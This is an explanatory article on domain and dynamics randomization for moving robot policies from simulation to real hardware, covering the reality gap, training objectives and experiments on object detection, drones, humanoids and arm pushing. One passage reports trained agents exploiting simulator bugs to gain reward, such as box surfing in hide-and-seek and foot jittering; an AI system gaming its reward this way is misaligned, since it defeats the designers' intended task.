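# Domain and dynamics randomization for transferring robot policies from simulation to reality

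## Simulators, the reality gap and two ways to train for it

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation so that what they learn still works on real hardware. Engineers train a robot's controller in many randomly varied simulations. The robot might weigh a little more in one and stand on a more slippery floor in the next. They hope the real robot will behave like one more variation. Randomizing physical quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay is called dynamics randomization, and randomizing textures, lighting, cameras and backgrounds is called visual randomization. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) list a dexterous robot hand, four-legged walking robots and a champion-level racing drone among the robots trained this way.

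### Why robots learn in simulation

Robots can learn by trial and error, but on real hardware the trials take a long time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites a 1994 experiment in which a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across took 65 hours to acquire a controller that avoided obstacles. Collecting real-world data is still slow. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that the robot-learning project RT-1 needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. Real robots also break, run out of battery and need someone to reset them between trials. Simulated robots have none of these problems, and current simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor.

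Robot policies are usually trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Many times a second, it receives the latest sensor readings and outputs a command, such as a target angle for each joint. The simulator computes what happens next, and a formula written by the engineer assigns that step a numerical reward, for example by adding points for moving at the requested speed and subtracting points for falling over. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, normally with later rewards counting for less. A training algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights to increase the return.

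Every simulator also contains numbers that describe the particular robot and surroundings it imitates, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, the Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for all these simulator parameters together. The expected return of a policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ is then

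J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E averages over chance events such as sensor noise and the starting position. Plain reinforcement learning maximizes J(π, ξ₀) for a single setting ξ₀, the engineer's best guess. Running the resulting policy on the real robot without further training is zero-shot transfer.

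### Why transfer fails

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the real robot. A simulator can be badly wrong about something a policy never relies on, so the reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small. Engineers can therefore shrink the performance gap without making the simulator perfect, and domain randomization depends on this.

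Some of the reality gap comes from wrong parameter values. If the simulator's friction coefficient is too low, for example, the policy typically sends motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving, as Muratore and colleagues describe. The direct remedy is system identification. Engineers send known commands to the real robot, record how it moves, and search for the parameters ξ that make the simulator reproduce that motion. This takes time on the robot, and some parameters are hard to measure, while others change as the robot ages.

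Other errors come from effects that the simulator leaves out altogether. Most robot simulators, for example, don't model the battery. On a real robot the voltage sags when several joints accelerate hard at once, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy had in training. Tuning the simulated masses and frictions can't reproduce this sag. Other omitted effects include play in the gears, links bending under load, and motors behaving differently when hot.

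Training makes both kinds of error worse because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the return, and exploiting a mistake in the physics can raise it a lot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek found a bug that let them surf on boxes past their opponents' forts. The bug was harmless in a game, but in early experiments for *The Open Ant* (2026), on a robot built for reinforcement-learning research, policies earned high simulated rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet.

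*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) illustrates how large the effect can be. Its simulators were neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state, trained on recordings of walking in which the robot never fell. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in these simulators, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. Training had led them into states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy known to walk, where the networks had no basis for predicting a fall. Singh used no hardware, so the figures describe a gap between learned and conventional simulators. They still show how an error that looks small on recorded data can ruin a policy that moves away from that data.

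### Jakobi's envelope of noise

The idea of training against varied simulators predates its current name and comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds controllers by scoring a population of them, keeping the better ones and mutating those. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs developed on simulated robots would fail on real ones. Three years later Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether adding noise to the simulation could help. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, from careful measurements of a real one. They then evolved neural-network controllers with no noise on sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount.

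A controller evolved in a simulator without noise circled its arena by making turns of exactly ninety degrees. The real Khepera never turns that precisely, so it drifted off course and hit obstacles on the side where the controller was blind. Too much noise also caused failures. One light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator moved forward only when chance noise pushed both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the quieter real robot, it jittered almost on the spot. The experimenters scored the match between simulated and real behaviour at about 8 out of 10 with measured noise, and between 5.4 and 6.8 in the other conditions. The scores were subjective and covered only five runs per condition, so the individual failures are better evidence than the averages.

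Jakobi argued in a 1997 paper that designers should vary the simulator between trials, because evolved controllers will come to rely on any noise that is present in every trial. He divided the simulator's contents into two groups. The robot-environment interactions that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals, vary slightly from trial to trial, enough to cover the designer's uncertainty about them. Everything else, including whatever the designer made up to fill gaps, varies so much that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring it. Jakobi's "radical envelope of noise hypothesis" is that controllers that still do well under these conditions will transfer to reality, however crude the simulator.

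The simulators were crude. In one task, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. Jakobi's program, about 300 lines of code, contained no T-junction. It moved the simulated robot from one endless corridor into another and randomized the sensor readings where the junction should have been. The simulation took about four hours of computing, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. The real Khepera then turned the correct way in all 60 runs.

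In the other task, a camera robot hanging from a frame had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps flashing at different rates. Controllers evolved earlier on the real machine had been about 80% reliable in steady light and had failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's controllers succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, and in 97 of 100 with the shapes swapped. However, Jakobi had to replace the type of network used in the earlier work because it never evolved to cope with the randomized simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomization. Randomization makes the learning problem harder, and too much of it prevents learning altogether. Both robots were mechanically simple, and Jakobi noted that the idea remained untested on legged machines.

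Muratore and colleagues trace today's domain randomization back to this work. In their view, the main difference is that recent methods vary the simulator's parameters directly. The quantity that training maximizes can therefore be stated in one line.

### Two objectives

Let Ξ be the training range, the set of parameter values from which training simulators may come. Domain randomization pursues the average-case objective:

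choose π to maximize E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn at random from Ξ according to a distribution p

In practice the training program draws a fresh ξ at the start of each episode and lets the usual algorithm raise the return averaged over episodes. The alternative is the worst-case objective, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, trace to robust control:

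choose π to maximize the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in Ξ

Here a policy's score is its return in the simulator where it performs worst. Nobody can check every ξ, so engineers approximate the minimum, often by training a second learner, called an adversary, to lower the policy's return.

To train for the average case, the designer must specify a probability distribution over the parameters. Even drawing friction uniformly between two limits assumes that every value between them is equally likely. To train for the worst case, the designer specifies only the set of allowed parameters or disturbances, and the minimization selects the worst from that set. Because this objective ignores how likely each value is, a single extreme value at the edge of the set can determine the whole policy.

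Jakobi's method was somewhere between the two. It evolved controllers using their average score over trials, but he wanted "reliably fit" controllers, meaning ones that did well on every trial.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a robot pushes an object with strength a and receives a return of −(a − ξ)². The parameter ξ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and the robot must choose the strength without knowing ξ.

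An engineer who trains only at the likelier value, ξ = 0, gets a = 0. The squared error is then 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, for a mean of 0.10. Average-case training minimizes 0.9a² + 0.1(a − 1)², whose derivative, 2a − 0.2, is zero at a = 0.1. Worst-case training minimizes the larger of a² and (a − 1)², and the minimum is where the two are equal, at a = 0.5.

| Training | Push a | Cost if ξ = 0 | Cost if ξ = 1 | Mean cost |
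|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ξ = 0 only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average-case | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Worst-case | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Randomization lowers the mean cost only slightly here, from 0.10 to 0.09. The worst-case push cuts the largest cost from 0.81 to 0.25, but its cost in the common situation is 25 times that of the average-case push.

Which push is better depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as how delicate the object is. If the object breaks whenever the cost exceeds 0.5, the average-case push breaks it one time in ten and the worst-case push never does. If it breaks whenever the cost exceeds 0.2, the average-case push still breaks it one time in ten, but the worst-case push breaks it every time.

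The probabilities matter just as much. If ξ = 1 has probability q, the average-case optimum is a = q, with a mean loss of q(1 − q), while the worst-case optimum stays at a = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, whatever q is. At q = 0.5 the two objectives choose the same push. At q = 0.001 the worst-case policy incurs a loss of 0.25 on every push to guard against an event that happens once in a thousand. Which objective is better therefore depends on how serious failure is and how likely each ξ is. He and Xu reach much the same conclusion for real systems, that worst-case training helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

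The size of the set matters too. If the designer adds ξ = 3 to be on the safe side, the worst-case push jumps to 1.5 and costs 2.25 in the commonest situation. Schott and colleagues describe where this leads in the limit: a policy that has to work equally well in any conceivable environment ends up choosing among its actions at random. (Both objectives in the example also assume a single blind push; a policy with memory could watch the result of one push and correct the next.)

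### Where the real robot lies

Both objectives concern only what happens inside Ξ, so their usefulness on hardware depends on how the real robot relates to that set. There are three possibilities.

If the true ξ lies inside the training range, training has covered the real robot, at least approximately. The remaining loss arises because one policy has to work for many robots, which requires compromise. Domain randomization aims for this situation, and *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) says the real system should be "likely to lie within the training distribution".

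The true ξ may instead lie outside the range, where neither objective gives any guarantee. In one set-up in Rizvi and Tomar's *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), the pendulum's true mass was 2.0, but the widest range around the initial guess stopped at 1.5. In the push example, if the true ξ is 2, the worst-case push has a cost of 2.25 and the average-case push 3.61. If it is −1, the costs are 2.25 and 1.21. A policy may still work outside the range, by luck or because of the nature of the task. Jakobi trained on corridors 13 to 23 centimetres wide, and the Khepera completed all 20 of its runs in a corridor 11 centimetres wide. A wider range or a better measurement can bring the true value back inside the range.

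Under structural mismatch, no setting of the parameters ξ reproduces the real robot's behaviour, so there is no true ξ to find. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, identify nonlinear motor behaviour and compliant ground contacts as two sources of this mismatch in walking humanoids. Training over a wider range of masses and frictions may still produce a policy cautious enough to handle these effects, but neither training objective guarantees this.

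Not every experiment can test all of these situations. Many researchers use a sim-to-sim test, in which a second simulator with hidden parameters stands in for the real robot. If both simulators run the same equations, as Rizvi and Tomar's do, the hidden parameters can fall inside or outside the range, but structural mismatch cannot occur.

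## Randomized images: object detectors, a drone and humanoids

When a policy works from camera images, reality almost never lies inside the training range, because a simple renderer can't reproduce the wood grain, loose cables and reflections of a real room at any setting. Two early experiments still succeeded with training images that looked nothing like reality, as long as there were enough different ones.

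### An object detector trained on random colours and checks

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a neural network that could locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. The network took in the image and output the object's coordinates. Its training pictures of the task all came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a basic built-in renderer. For each picture, the program randomized:

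- the positions of the objects on the table, including up to ten distractors of varying shape
- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern
- the number, position, direction and shininess of the lights
- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, its angle by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) and its field of view by up to 5%
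- the noise added to the image

The target's own colour was random too, so only its shape and size set it apart.

The test set was 480 real photographs of eight geometric solids, taken without controlling the light. The average error on these photographs was about 1.5 cm, comparable to that of traditional single-camera methods at a similar distance. On simulated images, the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

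Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomization one at a time. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of the training images barely increased the error when the object stood alone, but it quadrupled the error when distractors stood nearby and roughly tripled it when another object partly hid the target. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene. With 1,000 texturings, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images by adding new object arrangements left accuracy about the same. Given enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly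 as well as one pretrained on real photographs, which Tobin and colleagues had expected to need.

For the grasping test, a Fetch robot passed the estimated coordinates to standard motion-planning software. It picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes, and a can of Spam in 9 of 10 trials among groceries not seen in training. Only the perception was learned, and the planner supplied the movements, so errors in simulated physics had little chance to affect the results.

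### A drone trained in randomized hallways

A year earlier, in *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) had trained a network to steer a drone using images from its single camera. The network divided each image into a 41 by 41 grid and predicted how safely the drone could fly in the direction of each cell. The drone then flew towards the cell predicted to be safest. They trained the network in nine simulated hallways with random wall textures, lights and furniture.

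In one university building, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or one every 27 metres. In a second building, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, it flew 55 metres with four collisions. A simpler network, trained only to detect free space within a metre, collided about twice as often. Because both networks had trained on randomized images, the flights show that such training can transfer to reality, but not how much the randomization contributed.

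A separate test on 620 real hallway images measured that more directly. Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to mark the free space in each image. The network trained on the randomized hallways outperformed one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also outperformed a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the test images. The second comparison isolates the effect of randomization less well, because the scan included the geometry of only one hallway, while the randomized set included nine.

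The drone also crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. Training had included no such reflective structure. Randomizing wall textures does little to prevent such crashes, because the reflection has the shape of an open corridor.

### Why unrealistic variety can work

Sadeghi and Levine's explanation is that random surfaces force the network to use geometry. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an image depends on the scene's geometry g and its appearance c (colours, textures and lighting), and the network must predict a position y. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional average E[y | g, c]. If the program draws c independently of both g and y, then

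E[y | g, c] = E[y | g]

and the best possible predictor on the training images ignores appearance altogether. In a simulator with fixed colours nothing penalizes a shortcut. If the target is always the same red, a network can locate it by averaging the positions of the red pixels, which works perfectly until the real object is a different red. *GeoLoco* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a walking humanoid, with random lighting and ground materials meant to make the policy use the terrain's 3D shape.

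This explanation predicts that a network trained without randomization will do well in simulation and badly on real images. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) provides a clear test because the researchers trained its vision network with and without randomized rendering. The network estimated the cube's position, orientation and face angles from three cameras.

| Error | Simulated, randomized training | Real, randomized training | Simulated, no randomization | Real, no randomization |
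|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Top face angle | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

A uniformly random guess is wrong by 126.5° on average for orientation and by 90° for face angle. On real images, the network trained without randomization did about as well as guessing on both. Its lower angular errors in simulation are consistent with it having learned shortcuts there, though a fixed appearance also makes the task easier to learn. With randomization, orientation error was only 1.29° higher in reality than in simulation.

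However, this calculation describes only the best predictor on the training images, so it does not show how a network will handle an appearance it never saw in training. A network could also reach low training error by learning a separate rule for each kind of appearance. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports something close to this in an agent trained on a mixture of very dark and very light backgrounds. The agent formed clearly separate internal representations for the two groups, even though the background was irrelevant to the task. Adding a training penalty to keep the representations similar made the agent more robust to new backgrounds.

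*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) found mixed evidence for this explanation. When simulated arms had no joint sensors, randomization led their policies to use fewer and more reliable visual cues, as the explanation predicts. But under some training conditions, agents that coped with heavily randomized scenes failed on the simulator's plain default colours, which may look easy to a person but still lie outside the training range.

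This is a reason to include realistic images among the random ones, and graphics hardware now makes that practical. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), Xue, He and colleagues trained a humanoid to open doors using an ordinary colour camera. Across three kinds of door, success was 5 to 20% with no visual randomization, 66 to 70% with random solid colours and varied lighting, and 81 to 86% with realistic materials and varied lighting. The finished policy succeeded in 83% of its attempts on real doors, none of which the team had modelled in the simulator. *RoboRender* (2026) replaces randomized frames, which it calls visually incoherent, with generated photorealistic video that keeps the simulated geometry.

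### Which factors matter

Three experiments from 2026 varied the ingredients separately, and at first sight their results conflict.

In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk to objects and move boxes. They scanned real rooms with a phone, built photorealistic 3D copies and rendered what the robot's head camera would record. They trained four versions of the policy and tested in simulation how often each walked successfully when lighting and camera position varied. The version without randomization succeeded 41% of the time. Randomizing the camera raised this to 48%, randomizing the lighting to 87%, and randomizing both to 90%. On the real robot, the full system walked to its target in all 20 laboratory trials. Those trials didn't include an unrandomized policy, so they can't confirm the ranking found in simulation.

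Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, reached nearly the opposite ranking, and did so on hardware. They studied a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it in simulation on five two-armed tasks, such as clicking a bell and stacking bowls, and ran more than 10,000 real trials across the whole study. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates were:

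| Randomized in training | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Randomizing table height and camera position helped most, even though the table moved at most 3 cm up or down and the camera at most 1 cm. The real tests did not deliberately vary either one, only the tablecloth, lights, objects, distractors and object positions. Even with a white background, constant light and no distractors, the policy trained without randomization clicked the bell in only 1 of 20 trials. Randomizing the lighting raised that to 6, and randomizing the table height raised it to 14.

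One plausible reason is that a fixed table height gives the policy a shortcut. If the table never moves, an object's position in the image fully determines its position in space, so the policy needs no other evidence of depth. If the camera looks down at 45° and the real table is 3 cm higher than the simulated one, a policy using this shortcut will reach 3 cm too low and 3 cm too far, which is enough to miss a bell. Tobin and colleagues had deliberately fixed the table height in their simulator because a single uncalibrated camera gave them no reliable way to recover depth.

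Differences in the precision the tasks require therefore probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted a walk as successful if the robot stopped within half a metre of its target without hitting it. Their camera randomization covered 2 cm and 3°. Three degrees shifts the apparent direction of an object three metres away by about 16 cm, which a walking robot can tolerate and correct as it approaches. Their lighting range was much wider, with brightness varying nearly fourfold and light coming from any compass direction. They were thus comparing a large visual disturbance with a small spatial one, on a task where small spatial errors matter little. The difference between simulation and hardware can't fully explain the disagreement, because Jin and colleagues found the same order in their simulated tests.

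Jin and colleagues also found that redrawing the camera position at every time step, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points. The gain was 1.9 to 12.9 points for backgrounds and at most 2.3 for lighting. A ranking of these factors therefore depends partly on how often the program redraws them.

The test conditions matter even more, as Li, Zhang and Liu (2026) show in *ARSTAG*. Their system uses language-model agents to turn one photograph and an instruction into a simulated scene and training demonstrations. For a screw-grasping task, they removed one family of randomization at a time, retrained the policy, and tested it in simulation with that family held fixed, varied within the training range, or varied beyond it. "Background" below means panoramic photographs that surround the scene, and "geometry" means the table's size and position and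 the height of the robot's torso.

| Family removed | Test condition | Full randomization | Family removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Fixed | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Background | Within range | 77.5% | 0% |
| Background | Beyond range | 70.0% | 0% |
| Geometry | Fixed | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Geometry | Within range | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Geometry | Beyond range | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Randomizing the background lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points when the background stayed the same and raised it by 77.5 points when the background changed. Testing only on the unchanged background would therefore make randomization look harmful. The average-case objective creates this trade-off, since a policy trained for one situation can specialize in it. Each success rate comes from 40 layouts, so chance could explain the loss (29 successes against 35) but not plausibly the gain (31 against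 none).

A third family of randomizations, covering control delays and disturbed movements, had no such drawback. When nothing disturbed the robot, the success rate was 82.5% with or without it. When the test made the robot miss its first grasp and then moved the screw, the policy trained with full randomization succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the policy trained without the third family.

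The complete failure under new backgrounds also contrasts with the 41% that Wang and colleagues' unrandomized humanoid retained under altered lighting and camera positions. Replacing the whole background is a bigger change than relighting a familiar room. The starting networks may also matter. The humanoid's policy began as a large pretrained model, whereas Li and colleagues trained this type of policy from scratch, using only simulated images of the task.

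## Randomized physics: a robot arm pushing a puck

A policy for pushing an object is harder to transfer to a real robot than one for locating an object, because the result depends on physics throughout the push. Friction can vary across the underside of the object, and a slight change in where the robot touches it can send it in another direction. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used a pushing task to test whether randomized physics could prepare a policy for a real arm.

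### The task and the randomized parameters

A seven-jointed Fetch arm had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The puck was 13 cm across, and a push counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. About 25 times a second, the policy received 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck and output a change in the target angle of each joint. A motion-capture system tracked the real puck, so the policy needed no camera images.

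The reward was 0 when the puck was at the target and −1 otherwise, which gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. Peng and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed episodes as if the target had been where the puck ended up.

The program randomized 95 parameters, many of them the same quantity repeated for each link or joint.

| Parameter | Training range | Redrawn |
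|---|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times default | Every episode |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times default | Every episode |
| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times default | Every episode |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | Every episode |
| Puck friction coefficient | 0.1 to 5 | Every episode |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m | Every episode |
| Table height | 73 to 77 cm | Every episode |
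| Extra time between actions | 1 to 8 ms on average | Every step |
| Observation noise | 5% of each reading's usual spread | Every step |

The program drew values for masses, damping, friction and gains on a logarithmic scale, so that halving a value was as likely as doubling it. This matters when a range is wide. With friction coefficients between 0.1 and 5, uniform draws would put 18% of them below 1, whereas logarithmic draws put 59% there.

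The timing and the sensor errors, in the last two rows of the table, change at every step, so the policy can only learn to tolerate them, whereas a property like a link's mass stays the same for a whole episode, so a policy could in principle work it out and adjust. Each step lasted 40 ms plus a random extra drawn from an exponential distribution, and the program chose a new average for that distribution each episode. Peng and colleagues meant this as a simple model of the delay in the arm's controller.

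### A policy with memory and a critic that sees the parameters

The main policy was a recurrent network with an LSTM, a type of layer that carries information from one step to the next, so its actions could depend on how the arm and puck had responded so far. The real robot can't measure friction coefficients directly, but memory lets a policy infer something about them from the results of its actions.

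Training also used a second network, the value function or critic, which estimates how much return will follow from an action, and the policy is adjusted to favour actions with high estimates. Peng and colleagues gave this critic the true parameters ξ of the current simulator and called it "omniscient". A firm push might work on a sticky table but send the puck too far on a slippery one. If the critic's inputs leave out the friction, it has to average over both cases. Including it lets the critic separate the quality of the policy's decisions from the effect of the table. The robot doesn't need ξ at deployment, because it runs only the policy.

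Training took about 100 million steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. One real arm would have needed about 46 days of uninterrupted pushing. Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator, and the same commands produced visibly different movements in the real and simulated arms.

### Results on the real arm

They compared the recurrent policy with three feedforward ones. One of these received the previous eight states and actions, and another was trained without randomization. All the simulated tests used random parameters.

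| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless, with recent history | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of randomization, since only the training simulators differed. The memoryless policy succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with randomization and 0 of 10 without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that memory helps is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the policy with recent history in 14 of 20, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

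Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. The packet slid more easily than the bare puck, and its contents changed the contact in ways that a rigid puck could not reproduce exactly, whatever its mass and friction. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time, which is encouraging, though the lower friction itself may well have been within the training range, which spanned a factor of fifty.

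### Which parameters mattered

To find out which randomizations mattered, they trained more recurrent policies, each with one parameter held fixed, and ran them on the real arm.

| Training | Real successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Link masses fixed | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| Time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 | 29% |
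| No observation noise | 3 of 12 | 25% |

Timing and sensor noise mattered most, ahead of mass and friction, which one might expect to dominate a pushing task. Timing had a large effect even though the randomization added only 1 to 8 ms on average to a 40 ms step. The exact order is less certain because, with so few trials, the gap between fixed friction and fixed timing could be chance, but both are clearly worse than full randomization. Peng and colleagues didn't test the joint damping, controller gains or table height separately.

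They concluded that coping with controller delay and sensor noise is important for transfer. But delay and noise were also the only randomized quantities that changed at every step, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of modelling them from the benefit of making each step a little unpredictable. If most of the benefit comes from unpredictability, randomizing a long list of physical parameters may be unnecessary.

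### Random forces in place of random parameters

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested something close to that idea. They complained that published work tends to give the final randomization ranges and leave out the trial and error behind them. They chose their own ranges in three stages. First they guessed a range for each parameter. Then they ran a hand-written controller on the robot and in the randomized simulator, adjusting the ranges until the two sets of motions varied about equally. Finally they trained policies, tried them on the robot and adjusted the ranges again, up to twice. With as many as 67 parameters, some meaningful only inside the simulator's code, this took several days.

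Random force injection was the alternative. The simulator's parameters stay at their best-guess values, and at every time step the program adds a fresh random force to each joint and, where there is one, to the object. The equation of motion becomes

M(q) v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + contact forces + f

where q and v are the positions and velocities, M is the mass matrix, c collects gravity, friction and similar terms, τ is the motor torques, and f is the random force, with an average of zero. Only 7 to 13 force limits need setting, and Valassakis and colleagues did this in a few hours, with no adjustment after training. They adapted the equation from Jeong, Kay and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, where f was a neural network fitted to real recordings in order to correct the simulator.

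The robot was a Sawyer arm, and there were three tasks:

- reaching to within 1 cm of a point above a table
- pushing a block to within 3 cm of a target
- tilting a cardboard plate so that an object slid to within 2.3 cm of a target without falling off

Each policy had seven real-world trials per target, with three targets for reaching and pushing and one for sliding. The table shows the memoryless policies. For reaching, it gives only the real-world results, because all of these policies succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials.

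| Training | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Sliding, real | Object fell, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 100% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 55% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 100% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, plus sensor noise and delays | 71% | 64% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Valassakis and colleagues concluded only that random forces did no worse than randomized parameters and took far less work, and the results support little more than that. Random forces succeeded in 18 of 21 reaching trials, against 13 for randomized parameters, and had one more success in sliding. Only the pushing result, 17 successes against 7, is hard to attribute to chance. Even in pushing, the policy trained with randomized parameters solved just 55% of its simulated trials because the parameter ranges made the task hard to learn,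 so much of the difference arose before the policies were tested on the real robot. Better ranges might have closed the gap, but finding them takes the work that random forces avoid.

The methods that adapted online performed poorly. The recurrent policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded at the reaching task in 99% of simulated trials but 14% of real ones. Two other, more elaborate methods also failed. One estimated the simulator's parameters from recent motion and passed them to the policy. It never solved the reaching task, even in simulation, and its pushing policy was too dangerous to test fully. The other began with ten exploratory movements and summarized the robot's response. Its success rate at reaching fell from 97% in simulation to 5% on the real arm.

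Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn about its surroundings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues trained their recurrent policy on episodes of about four seconds, shorter than any on the Sawyer. Differences in the learning algorithm and its tuning are at least as plausible. The two papers' pushing scores aren't directly comparable, because a puck 5 cm from the target would have passed Peng and colleagues' test but failed Valassakis and colleagues' test.

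### What a random force can imitate

It may seem odd that an arbitrary push could prepare a robot for a wrong mass or a sticky joint. The reason is that errors in the physics ultimately act as missing or surplus forces. Take one joint with simulated inertia m and damping b, and suppose that the real values are m + Δm and b + Δb. If the motor applies a torque u, the real joint obeys

(m + Δm)a + (b + Δb)v = u

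where a is acceleration and v is velocity. Moving the errors to the other side gives

ma + bv = u − (Δm·a + Δb·v)

The left side is the original simulator, so the real joint moves exactly as the simulated one would under an extra torque of −(Δm·a + Δb·v). Cha and colleagues rearrange the equations the same way for a whole humanoid, turning errors in masses, contacts and motors into extra torques at the joints. The argument also holds for errors that don't correspond to any simulator parameter. A force can stand in for a dragging cable or a sticking bearing, which makes the method attractive under structural mismatch. Rizvi and Tomar classify the Sawyer results as a case of this mismatch.

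However, random forces redrawn at every step don't reproduce a lasting error well. A constant unmodelled force changes the velocity by the same amount at each step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. Independent random forces of the same typical size partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as √n. After 100 steps, the constant force has changed the velocity ten times as much. Random forces strong enough to match the effect of a heavy payload would disrupt everything else the robot does.

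Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, found this weakness in four-legged robots and proposed a remedy. They redrew random joint torques at every control update in half of their training simulators, and in the other half they drew a torque offset once and held it for the whole episode. They then tested the policies in a different simulator, on random staircases, with the robot's body weighing from 22 to 65 kg, compared with 27 kg in training. Using only torques redrawn at every update produced the weakest policy. The half-and-half mixture had a success rate 53% better on average when the mass varied, and it was competitive with a conventional system that combined extensive parameter randomization with a learned model of the motors. Policies trained with the mixture also walked on two real robots.

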